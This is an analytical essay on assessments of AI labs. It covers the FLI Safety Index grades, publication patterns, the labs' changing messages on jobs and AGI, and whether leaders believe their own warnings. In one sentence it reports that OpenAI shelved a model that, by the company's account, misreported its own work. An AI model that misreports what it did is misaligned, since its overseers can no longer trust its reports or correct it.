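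The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) relies more on expert judgement. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, safety benchmarks, journalism and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Robert Trager of Oxford, who studies AI governance, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode. Each expert gave letter grades in the domains they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. The table shows the overall results and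 three of the domains. "Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from future AI systems.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
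| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The letter grades make some small differences look larger because the institute rounds down. Anthropic missed a B-, which starts at 2.7, by 0.04 points, and OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02. One sentence in the institute's report gives OpenAI a C+. If all seven experts had graded every domain, raising about three of OpenAI's 42 grades from C to C+ would have been enough to earn it a C+ overall. OpenAI's fall from a C+ in the previous edition therefore means little by itself, but Meta is clearly well behind the top three. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the experts disagreed, although they can do so for the White House study.

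The Index's most widely reported finding is that the four highest-scoring companies have diluted or dropped their promises to pause, whatever their rivals do, when a model comes close to a danger threshold. The revised policies of Anthropic and OpenAI support this finding for those two companies. According to the Index's summary, "reviewers" believe this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but in the detailed findings these are the words of one reviewer, writing about Anthropic. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) attributes the view to the panel.

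The panel nevertheless gave Anthropic the highest grade of any company for its safety framework, and praised its detailed definitions and thresholds. A framework can be more thorough than its rivals and still commit the company to less than it once did, so the grade doesn't show whether a lab has kept to its earlier promises.

The institute also concludes that reassuring messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI make stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Much of its evidence concerns politics. OpenAI opposed California's SB 53, changed its position on an Illinois bill within a month, and was connected to Leading the Future, a political fund. This is reasonable evidence that a company's lobbying doesn't match its public statements, but it doesn't show much about how carefully the company tests its models.

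### The institute's position and the companies' replies

The Future of Life Institute is openly a campaigning organisation. Its home page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and an invitation to take action. Its president, Max Tegmark, said when the Index came out that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". The report ends by calling on labs to honour their pause pledges whatever their competitors do. Axios points out that several panel members share the institute's concerns about advanced AI.

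This outlook affects what the Index measures. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. That is a political position, and a careful lab could reject it. Another indicator records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Neither seems to have affected grades much. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, but the company still got a D for information sharing.

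Making existential safety a sixth of the total mattered more. Without that domain, Anthropic would rise to a B- and OpenAI to a C+, while Google DeepMind would still have a C. The order of the top four would not change. A reader who thinks the institute worries too much about extinction can therefore reject the low overall grades and still accept most of the ranking.

Mistral, the French developer that came last, objected that the Index penalises open models, which customers can download and adapt with their own safety controls. It told Axios that a few companies deciding "behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" was itself a risk. The complaint is fair for some indicators, such as the one on preventing customers from removing a model's safeguards, but Mistral had also published no safety framework, which an open developer can do as easily as a closed one. Tegmark said the institute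 had contacted Mistral about the survey "many, many times", according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*.

Companies said little about the previous edition, from December 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety "at pace with capabilities" and that xAI sent an apparently automated reply, "Legacy media lies". Neither reply disputed a specific grade, though the press offices may not have had time to check the grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among the companies that did not immediately respond.

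### What published research shows about priorities

Researchers can also learn about a lab's priorities from the scientific work it publishes. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, using a language model to help classify titles and abstracts. For most comparisons, they divided credit by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

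The companies' safety research focused on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues then searched for keywords linked to risks from deployed products, including medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasion, factual errors and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers matched, compared with 6% of the universities'. They conclude that the companies "severely neglect" these risks.

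That conclusion looks too strong when the companies are compared with universities, which have no AI products to protect and published only slightly more on these subjects. The companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability as a whole, 16% compared with 12% for universities.

The breakdown by topic supports the charge of commercial bias better than the totals do. About 1.6% of the companies' papers dealt with accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors, twice the universities' share. About 0.5% of the companies' papers dealt with misinformation, compared with 1.5% of the universities'. Customers notice inaccurate answers, while the harm from misinformation falls largely on other people, so a company guided by sales would produce roughly this pattern. However, the numbers are small, with only eight company papers on misinformation, and a keyword search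 will miss papers that use other terms.

Research papers are harder to fake than statements of concern. A lab that publishes alignment research for several years must be paying people to do it. But a lack of papers doesn't mean that no work is being done. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection, although companies widely use both to control their products' output. Someone must be building and testing these systems without publishing the results. The researchers also excluded system cards, where labs discuss some of the same risks.

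AI labs seem to have published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding work for competitive reasons. A lab that publishes fewer safety papers could therefore be doing less safety research or keeping more of it secret. The work it withholds could also reflect badly on it. Companies hold records of how their products behave with real users, and Strauss and colleagues argue that the risk of lawsuits discourages companies from publishing evidence of harm. The researchers want companies to give accredited researchers access to these records, with legal protection for both sides.

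### Whether the scores agree

Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta appear in both the White House study and the July 2026 Index. The White House study ranks them in that order, and the Index reverses the first two. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because two unrelated rankings would agree this closely one time in six. Of the 24 possible orders of four companies, four match the White House order exactly or differ from it by one swap of neighbours. Both rankings also draw heavily on what the companies publish, so a lab that documents its work thoroughly will tend to do well on both, whatever it does in private.

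The researchers also handle missing information differently. The White House study gives a company zero if it has published nothing about protecting its model weights. The Future of Life Institute leaves spending on this kind of security out of the Index because companies so rarely disclose it. The institute's approach avoids punishing secrecy that may be justified, but it also means that a lab with poor security isn't marked down for it. The Index's experts disagreed about how to interpret missing information. Some found little to evaluate in the whistleblowing records of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. All three companies got an F for governance and accountability.

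The clearest disagreement is about what labs ought to be doing. Strauss and colleagues think an ideology of existential risk has drawn researchers away from the harms of products in use. The Index's experts gave six of the nine companies an F for existential safety and complained that even the leaders have no credible plan. A lab that moved researchers from alignment to medical misinformation would please Strauss and colleagues but disappoint the Index's experts. Anyone combining the two assessments into a single measure of whether a lab is responsible would first have to decide which risks matter most.

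### Writing for the graders

A published rubric shows companies how to raise their scores. The Future of Life Institute encourages this by listing ways each company could improve its future results "with relatively modest effort". Some suggestions would be difficult to follow, such as Anthropic restoring its old promise to pause, but others mainly require a document, such as a whistleblower policy. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, which makes results easier to compare over time but also gives companies a stable target.

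There is little sign yet that companies have learned to exploit the Index. The top score was 2.64 in the summer of 2025 and 2.66 a year later. Scores might have risen more without the two new indicators on military use and safety incidents, or if the experts had not become stricter. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was influencing discussions inside companies, and took responses from more than half of them as a sign that "they care". But Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies answered for the previous edition, so the share has fallen slightly, and xAI has stopped responding.

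The Index's assessment of whistleblowing provides the best evidence that a company can have a good policy and still behave poorly, because it covers both the companies' policies and their records. The experts found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not lived up to their policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company had enforced an agreement that stopped a person from criticising it, which a rubric covering only the policy would have missed.

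A policy that a company publishes to improve its grade can still do some good. Employees can quote a whistleblower policy back to the company, for example. To tell whether anything besides the paperwork has changed, researchers could separate the indicators that a company can satisfy by publishing a document from those that depend on outsiders, such as benchmark results and independent tests. A lab that improves only on the first kind has probably improved only its paperwork. Researchers could also keep some criteria secret until they have collected the evidence. The White House study had this advantage by accident, because the researchers worked out their detailed criteria as they scored, after the companies had published their documents.

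## How researchers explain the labs' changed message on jobs and AGI

Some of the labs' most influential statements are forecasts, which rubrics for scoring promises don't cover. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. A year later he was describing how AI might expand the work people do, and Sam Altman told a conference in Sydney that he had been wrong to expect more job losses by then. Economists and journalists have offered several explanations, including reassuring data and upcoming share sales. Researchers have to establish how much the message changed before choosing between these explanations, and it changed less than many headlines suggested.

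### What Altman and Amodei said

The best evidence comes from Sam Altman's and Dario Amodei's own essays and from reports that quote their interviews at length. Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. *AI's big messaging pivot*, a May 2026 blog post by the economist Noah Smith, traces Altman's older statements. Three reports quote later interviews: Rogelberg (2026), *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*; Lichtenberg (2026), *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*; and *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*.

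| Date | Speaker | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Altman | The price of many kinds of labour "will fall toward zero" | Smith |
| September 2024 | Altman | "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do", though the work may not look like "real jobs" | Smith |
| May 2025 | Amodei | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | Lichtenberg |
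| June 2025 | Altman | "A lot of jobs will go away", but people are good at finding new things to do | Rogelberg |
| January 2026 | Amodei | AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" and could create a lasting underclass | Lichtenberg |
| 5 May 2026 | Amodei | If AI does 90% of a job, the other 10% can grow to fill people's time, but AI's speed could bring "big disruption" | Lichtenberg |
| 26 May 2026 | Altman | AI has eliminated fewer entry-level white-collar jobs than he expected, but the risk "still may" materialise | Rogelberg |
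| June 2026 | Amodei | AI will create opportunities, but there is "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" | Amodei |

Altman changed his estimate of how soon AI would eliminate entry-level jobs and called the old one a mistake. According to *'We try to think out loud'* (2026), an account by the conference host, CommBank, he said OpenAI had been "roughly right" on technology and "pretty wrong" on social and economic effects. He did not change his view that people would find new work. He had expressed that view in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, where he also wrote that most jobs would "change more slowly than most people think" (quoted in Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*). In January 2025 he told an interviewer, "We always find new jobs" (Fortune, 2025).

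Smith therefore calls the shift "more evolution than revolution". On his evidence, Altman's views changed more between 2021 and 2024, well before most reporters noticed a change. Some specialists also missed it. In a Carnegie Endowment paper on the jobs debate, Tawil grouped Altman with Amodei among "the alarmed".

Amodei's message changed even less. On 5 May he said that companies could use AI to do the same work with fewer resources or more work with the same resources. Kahn (2026) shows in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* that Amodei had set out the same choice in January. His more hopeful argument in May was the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who saw that total coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient. If AI makes lawyers ten times as productive, legal work gets cheaper and people buy more of it. But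 the number of lawyers falls unless people buy at least ten times as much.

Amodei had also made this argument before. A footnote in his June essay refers readers to his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, for why AI's pace might overwhelm the Jevons effect. In May he presented the hopeful mechanism before its limits, but in June he went back to starting with the danger.

Journalists often dropped the qualifications. Rogelberg begins by writing that both men are "admitting they were wrong", but only Altman admits an error in the quotes Rogelberg includes. The article also gives Amodei's forecast as 50% of white-collar jobs, omitting "entry-level", which makes the forecast seem more extreme and the retreat from it larger. Fortune gave Lichtenberg's July article two titles. In one, Amodei "was wrong", and in the other, which the article supports, the bloodbath has not happened "yet".

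The choice of starting date can reverse the apparent direction of change in the labs' message. Briefly's *Stop calling it inevitable* summarises an early 2026 commentary that accused AI executives of switching from reassurance to warnings. Old statements can also look new. In November, Puri's (2026) *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* presented Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs as news, although he had been making it for 18 months. Researchers should date each statement by when the speaker made it.

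### How OpenAI describes its goal

Smith also noticed that OpenAI was writing less about AGI. He correctly counted 12 mentions in its 2018 Charter and two in its 2026 principles, a sixfold drop. The Charter has about 430 words and *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) has about 1,100, so the rate fell about fifteenfold, from about 28 mentions per thousand words to fewer than two.

Synonyms explain only a little of the difference. The 2026 text uses "superintelligence" and "truly general AI" once each. Counting both would bring the rate to 3.6 per thousand words, still just over an eighth of the 2018 rate. A change of subject probably explains more. The Charter is mostly about how OpenAI would behave on the way to AGI, whereas the principles also cover products, data centres and the cost of computing.

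OpenAI's omissions are more informative than the count. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while the principles give no definition and emphasise that AI will give people "more capability and agency", which fits the gentler message on jobs. The principles also omit OpenAI's promise in the Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. In the principles, OpenAI says only that it expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts".

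OpenAI's principles and its *Built for broad benefit* both repeat its mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, the latter alongside the statement that "AI should work for people". The changes in its message therefore don't show that it has given up on AGI. OpenAI has also renamed its goal before. According to the programmer Simon Willison, who compared the mission statements in its tax filings, the first one used the term "digital intelligence".

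Smith points out that OpenAI has removed a clause about AGI from its agreement with Microsoft, so its obligations under the agreement no longer depend on that term. Since a contract involves money, this is a more serious change than rewording a website. But OpenAI could want the clause gone whatever it was building, because a dispute over whether it had reached AGI would be expensive.

### Five explanations and what they predict

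MIT economist David Autor gave the Wall Street Journal two possible explanations for the shift (Bindley, 2026, *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario*). Technology leaders may have noticed that the labour market was not "imploding" as fast as they had expected, or they may have realised that it was "simply bad business" to announce that "your great new product will destroy the economy". Both explanations could be true of the same person.

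"Bad business" can mean that a forecast angers the public, worries investors or helps a competitor. The labs may also have changed what they want to build. The table lists the different evidence researchers should expect to find under each explanation.

| Explanation | Timing | Private statements | Product design |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labour-market evidence | The message softens after data contradict the forecast | Internal forecasts soften too | No change needed |
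| Public hostility | It softens after bad polls or attacks | Staff discuss the wording while their forecasts stay the same | No change needed |
| Coming share sale | It softens as the sale approaches and may harden afterwards | Executives or bankers link the wording to investors | No change needed |
| Competition | One lab softens when a rival becomes known for predicting job losses | Staff discuss the rival's reputation | Features that help workers, if these win customers |
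| Change of aim | Product plans change before the message or with it | Teams receive new goals | More tools that people direct, fewer that work alone |

### Labour-market evidence and public hostility

The labour market gave Altman a good reason to change his mind. Rogelberg reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, had found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stayed unemployed. Other executives also changed their minds. In a survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, which Bindley cites, the share of chief executives expecting AI investment to cause significant reductions in headcount fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. Few chief executives sell AI models, so the labs' publicity problems can't easily explain the fall, though some chief executives may have been following the labs'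 lead.

Some of the reassuring evidence was months old by May. In February, Fortune (2026) had quoted Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab arguing that companies were blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes. The delay before the message changed is not very suspicious, because Altman was wrong about how many jobs would have gone "by now", and that kind of error becomes clear gradually.

New evidence explains Altman's remarks well but Amodei's poorly. It could not have refuted Amodei's May 2025 forecast, which was for one to five years ahead, because that period (May 2026 to May 2030) had barely begun when he spoke about the Jevons paradox. In June 2026 he went back to stressing lasting job losses. A month later, with much the same data available, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market and expected none on unemployment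 within a year. He did find that hiring of young workers had weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI.

OpenAI also had a publicity problem. In April 2026 Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said that the industry needed "to do a much better job" of explaining why AI would be good for people. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, also cites an NBC News poll in which 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. A week before the article was published, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home.

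The best evidence for the publicity explanation is that Lehane, a senior executive, called for a more positive message less than six weeks before Altman delivered one in his Sydney interview. But Lehane also said that the extreme predictions "haven't come to fruition", so OpenAI may have been responding to both the data and the polls. *Tech Giant CEOs Retreat From AI Jobs Apocalypse Predictions Amid Revenue Push* quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who told Time magazine that it was "hard to say" whether the labs had changed their forecasts or only the narrative.

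Anthropic responded differently to the same public. In June Amodei "completely" rejected the idea that AI needs "better marketing" and said people were worried because the risks were real. One would not expect that from a company trying to calm the public, though a chief executive could write it for effect.

### Why a coming share sale proves little

Rogelberg's headline links the softer message to both companies' plans to sell shares, and Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* notes the same timing. It is reasonable to suspect a connection, since a company about to go public has a strong motive to avoid frightening voters and regulators. But even the order of events is uncertain. Briefs' *Sam Altman Just Walked Back His Biggest AI Prediction* (2026) places Altman's remarks weeks before OpenAI's filing in one sentence and a few days after it in another.

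Coincidences of this kind are common because the labs raise money so often. If a lab spends eight months of every year within two months of a funding round or a filing, two-thirds of its statements will fall in those months, whatever their subject. To show that fundraising affects the message, researchers would need to find that labs soften it more often near rounds and filings than at other times.

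Critics have also used the money motive to explain the opposite message. In February 2026, a commentary in Fortune argued that the labs needed to promise an economic transformation to justify billions in funding, and that claiming they would wipe out half of entry-level jobs served this purpose. The dates also fit this theory, since Amodei repeated his warning in September 2025, the same month Anthropic raised billions of dollars, according to Entrepreneur's *The CEO of a $183 Billion AI Startup*. If frightening and comforting forecasts both attract investors, we can't use a need for money to predict which kind an executive will choose.

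A defender of the theory could reply that private investors want a revolution while public investors want calm. This version predicts more clearly that both labs should have softened their message as they approached a public listing, but Anthropic didn't. In the week of Altman's interview, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might displace human labour "at very large scale", as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reports. Anthropic announced its confidential draft filing in June, the same month that Amodei's essay warned of enduring job loss.

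Amodei does not seem to have changed his message after the sale either. In December, when Anthropic's shares were already trading, he said that risks to employment could affect how fast the United States deploys AI, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026). That report is limited evidence because it is very short and doesn't identify the occasion.

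Leaders whose companies were not planning a share offering also became more optimistic. Bindley quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Andy Jassy of Amazon, whose companies have been publicly traded for years, on AI's potential to create jobs. Both companies had cut thousands of jobs, which gave their leaders other reasons to sound hopeful. A share offering can also push a company to give warnings, as the long risk section of Anthropic's prospectus shows.

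Private messages would be stronger evidence than dates, but few have become public. In November 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Amodei, while still working at OpenAI, had suggested immersive video games for people who lost their jobs to AI. Thakker (2026), in *Amodei Video Games for AI Job Losses*, separates what the newspaper reported from what remains unconfirmed. Amodei left OpenAI before Anthropic existed, so if the report is accurate, he expected mass job losses years before Anthropic had investors. That counts against the theory that he invented the warnings to raise money.

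24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CEO on AI job losses* (2026) misread the same story, presenting the old internal remark as something Amodei had just told the newspaper. It then inferred that Anthropic expected job losses sooner than its public statements suggest. But the remark dates from 2020 or earlier, so it can't support a conclusion about Anthropic's expectations in 2026.

### Competition and a change of aim

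Altman said in Sydney that he did not expect the jobs apocalypse that "some of the companies in our space advocate or talk about", as quoted in Benzinga's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Not Lead To A Global 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). Smith discusses the theory that OpenAI saw a chance to present itself as the company that helps workers, because Anthropic, which had recently overtaken it in revenue and valuation, had become known for predicting job losses.

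If this explanation is right, the two labs' messages should have diverged, and in May and June they did. But they would also have diverged if Altman and Amodei simply disagreed. Altman was already predicting new kinds of work in 2024, well before Anthropic overtook OpenAI, so competition can't be why he first adopted that view, though it may explain why he emphasised it in May 2026.

The evidence for a change of aim is thin. In June, Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) described building products that make people "more capable, not just faster". Amodei presents this stated intention as an old one, writing that Anthropic "always" tries to help customers find new uses for AI instead of focusing only on savings. The framework also warns that retraining and job matching may fail if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, so Anthropic has not ruled out building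 such a substitute.

OpenAI has continued to make its models more independent. The model it shelved in September 2026 was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, which is progress towards the "highly autonomous systems" described in its Charter. Such a model could replace a worker or let one worker supervise several projects, so observers can't infer OpenAI's aim from the product alone. Internal targets would be better evidence, particularly whether OpenAI rewards its teams for what people achieve with the model or for what the model completes alone.

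New evidence and OpenAI's wish for a more popular message together explain most of what Altman said, and rivalry probably affected how he said it. Amodei hardly changed his forecast, so his case needs much less explanation. Whether either man believes his AGI forecasts is a separate question.

### Whether the message could change the product

Smith suspects that much of the new message is public relations, but welcomes it anyway. He expects many AI researchers to keep privately believing that AGI will make people obsolete. But he thinks they may come to believe that AI will assist workers if they keep repeating it, or at least start thinking about how to make it true. Their research might then "subtly evolve in a more labor-augmenting direction". The economist Daron Acemoglu has argued that society should steer AI towards complementing people. Smith doubts that a society can dictate the economic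 value of a technology before it exists, but he thinks the developers can choose what to work on.

Smith expects a lab's new message to come first and lead to changes in its plans, whereas a lab that had changed its aim would usually alter its plans before describing them. Finding no change in OpenAI's products in the summer of 2026 would therefore not refute him. A fairer test would compare the products and internal targets of 2027 or 2028 with those from before the message changed.

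Customers may push the labs in the other direction. Smith himself notes that talk of replacing people might appeal to corporate customers and investors who hope to eliminate labour costs. If those customers pay more for a system that does a whole job than for one that helps an employee do it, the labs will have a strong reason to build the first kind, whatever they tell the public.

Forecasts can also affect employers directly. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted by Axios, argues that a technology executive who predicts AI everywhere is trying to get listeners to make it happen. A manager who believes junior jobs are about to disappear may stop hiring juniors, and one who expects demand to grow may hire more. Either forecast would then look more accurate partly because people acted on it, which makes it harder to judge from later employment data who was right.

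## Whether lab leaders believe their own predictions and warnings

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei could profit from their forecasts and still believe them, and neither fact would show whether the forecasts are right. People who argue about the labs often treat profit, belief and accuracy as one question. A critic may show that a warning helps a company raise money, then conclude that nobody there believes it or that it is false. A defender may treat evidence of the speaker's sincerity as a reason to accept the warning.

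Two forecasts about mathematics in Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) show that whether a forecast is sincere or self-interested is a separate question from whether it is accurate. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who invests in AI companies and so had something to gain, was one of the few people to predict that AI would soon solve important open problems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the labs, called this "pure fantasy", but it came true within about 15 months. Todd, a writer who had argued that AGI might well arrive by 2030, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027. He presumably meant it, since a higher number would have suited his argument better. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize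 problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow.

A motive for making a statement weakens it as evidence but doesn't make it false. A roofer who tells you that your roof leaks will profit from the repair, but you can still check the claim by looking for water in the attic.

### Mollick's reading of the labs

Mollick (2025) wrote *Prophecies of the Flood*, subtitled "What to make of the statements of the AI labs?", after lab researchers began to predict AGI within a year or two. He first gave reasons to doubt these predictions. The insiders were raising capital and boosting share prices, and were perhaps "convincing themselves of their own historical importance". Confident predictions about technology have often been decades early. The models of the time failed at some tasks that looked easier than the ones they did well. Even if AGI arrived as predicted, organisations would take a long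 time to change.

Yet the insiders "appear genuinely convinced", he wrote. He added that their certainty alone wouldn't matter, but that public test results had begun to show why they might be so certain. OpenAI had just announced o3, a model that spent extra time working through hard problems.

| Test | Earlier mark | o3's score | Mollick's caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level questions | 81% for people with PhDs in their own specialty, 34% outside it | 87% | The questions were public, so o3 may have trained on them |
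| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2%, the best previous AI score | 25% | Only a tenth of its correct answers were to research-level problems, and most of those relied on shortcuts |
| ARC-AGI, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI | Lower for all previous AIs and for the human baseline | 87.5% | The run used a lot of expensive computing |

OpenAI had published these scores itself, and almost nobody outside the company had used o3. Mollick therefore also described his own test. He asked Google's Deep Research, a research agent, to compare ways of funding start-ups, a subject close to the entrepreneurship course he had taught for over a decade. The agent read 173 websites and wrote a 17-page report with 118 references. He found no obvious errors, but he thought the report was a bit shallow and weak where the evidence conflicted.

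Mollick's argument makes the insiders' sincerity more plausible because it offers a non-financial reason for their belief. Someone who watched the best FrontierMath score jump from 2% to 25% could become convinced without thinking about investors. The argument is weaker evidence that the insiders were right. People who expect AGI are more likely to join a lab, and those who stop expecting it are more likely to leave, so broad agreement inside a lab shows little. Later FrontierMath results are better evidence. By Todd's figures, the top score reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

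Lab leaders can also believe their predictions without knowing whether they are right. In May 2026 Mollick told an audience of corporate leaders that he spends his time talking to AI labs and chief executives, and that "nobody knows anything" (Fortune, 2026).

In June 2026 Mollick judged that Anthropic, "or parts of it", was sincerely worried about misuse but had not convinced people. The qualification is sensible, since a company's safety researchers may be worried while its sales staff are not. Failing to convince people is poor evidence of insincerity, because listeners who know that a company may gain from a warning will discount it even when it is honest.

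By November, Mollick was more concerned that the warnings were crowding out other topics, a complaint that would apply even if every warning were sincere and correct. In an Axios interview, *Wharton's Mollick* (Mills, 2026), he said that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse" but that the subject is "stealing all the attention". He wanted more discussion of AI's effects on work and schools, and of benefits such as a universal tutor.

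### The argument that warnings are marketing

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna make one of the fullest academic cases against the warnings in their book *The AI Con*. Its cover text describes fears of an AI takeover as symptoms of corporate hype. In the book, they call people who fear AI and people who celebrate it "two sides of the same coin", because both assume that AI's development is inevitable and that it will be autonomous and powerful.

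Some critics see the labs' warnings as advertising. Bender told the BBC that the warnings are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails". The argument is strongest when the same skill makes a model both dangerous and useful. Security teams, for example, would pay for the hacking ability that led Anthropic to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. The argument is weaker for the model OpenAI shelved in September, which the company said misreported its own work, because few customers want a model that does that.

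Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, also provides some evidence against this part of the case. He examined more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, so companies apparently advertise AI to the public as convenient. If the warnings are advertising, they are more likely aimed at investors and officials.

Bender argues that when companies say "AI", they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", a remark quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). Literary Hub's *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine* traces this way of raising money to the Cold War, when AI researchers won American defence money with huge claims and little evidence. Marcus argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that whenever people cry that AI will kill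 everyone, they prompt venture capitalists to "toss in billions more".

Warnings may have helped attract investment, but revenue gave investors a simpler reason to invest. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. To separate the two causes, researchers could compare investment in the weeks after a prominent warning with investment in the weeks after a successful product launch. They could also compare labs whose leaders often warn of catastrophe with labs whose leaders don't.

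Critics also argue that warnings help the labs steer regulation. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru calls the result "regulatory capture", in which companies bend the rules meant to restrain them. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses the leaders of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to escape liability under existing laws. Bender and Hanna had argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that regulators should rely on research into harms such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography instead of "glorified press releases about existential risks".

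The labs' position in September 2026 only partly fits this. Altman and Amodei both called for regulation and for independent tests before release, which goes well beyond self-policing. But a large lab might welcome tests it can easily pass and still resist paying for harm. Google, for example, has asked governments to be cautious about liability for AI. The bills a lab supports and opposes are therefore better evidence of capture than its warnings.

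One argument from Bender and Hanna, quoted in Eye magazine, bears directly on sincerity. They say people "ostensibly concerned with the future of humanity" ought to be building political will to decarbonise, whereas the labs are in a "mad dash towards ever-larger models". Someone who thinks AI is the more urgent danger could reasonably disagree about climate, but it is harder to explain why people who fear AI would build it. Anthropic answers that less careful labs would carry on without it. Marcus thinks insiders have found ways to justify continuing, but people can sincerely believe a self-serving justification, so continuing to build AI doesn't settle what they believe.

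Even critics accept that some of the fear is sincere. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) write that a subculture in the industry "fervently believes" it is building a machine god. They argue that this belief is wrong and serves large technology companies.

### The September 2026 debate

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that drew worldwide attention. He wrote, in lines that Marcus quotes, that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He added that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, this counts against the marketing theory, under which we would expect more alarm in public than in private.

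Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. An employee of a company that is about to sell shares has little obvious reason to admit that. But Hubinger's estimate covers the years to 2036, so it is compatible with a much smaller risk by 2030, the date in Coxon's post.

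Coxon had spent about three years at the two labs, mainly at OpenAI. Marcus accepts that this qualifies Coxon to describe how people there think, though presumably not all of them think alike. He denies that it qualifies Coxon to predict extinction. The distinction is fair, because Coxon's testimony is good evidence of what people at the labs believe but much weaker evidence that they are right.

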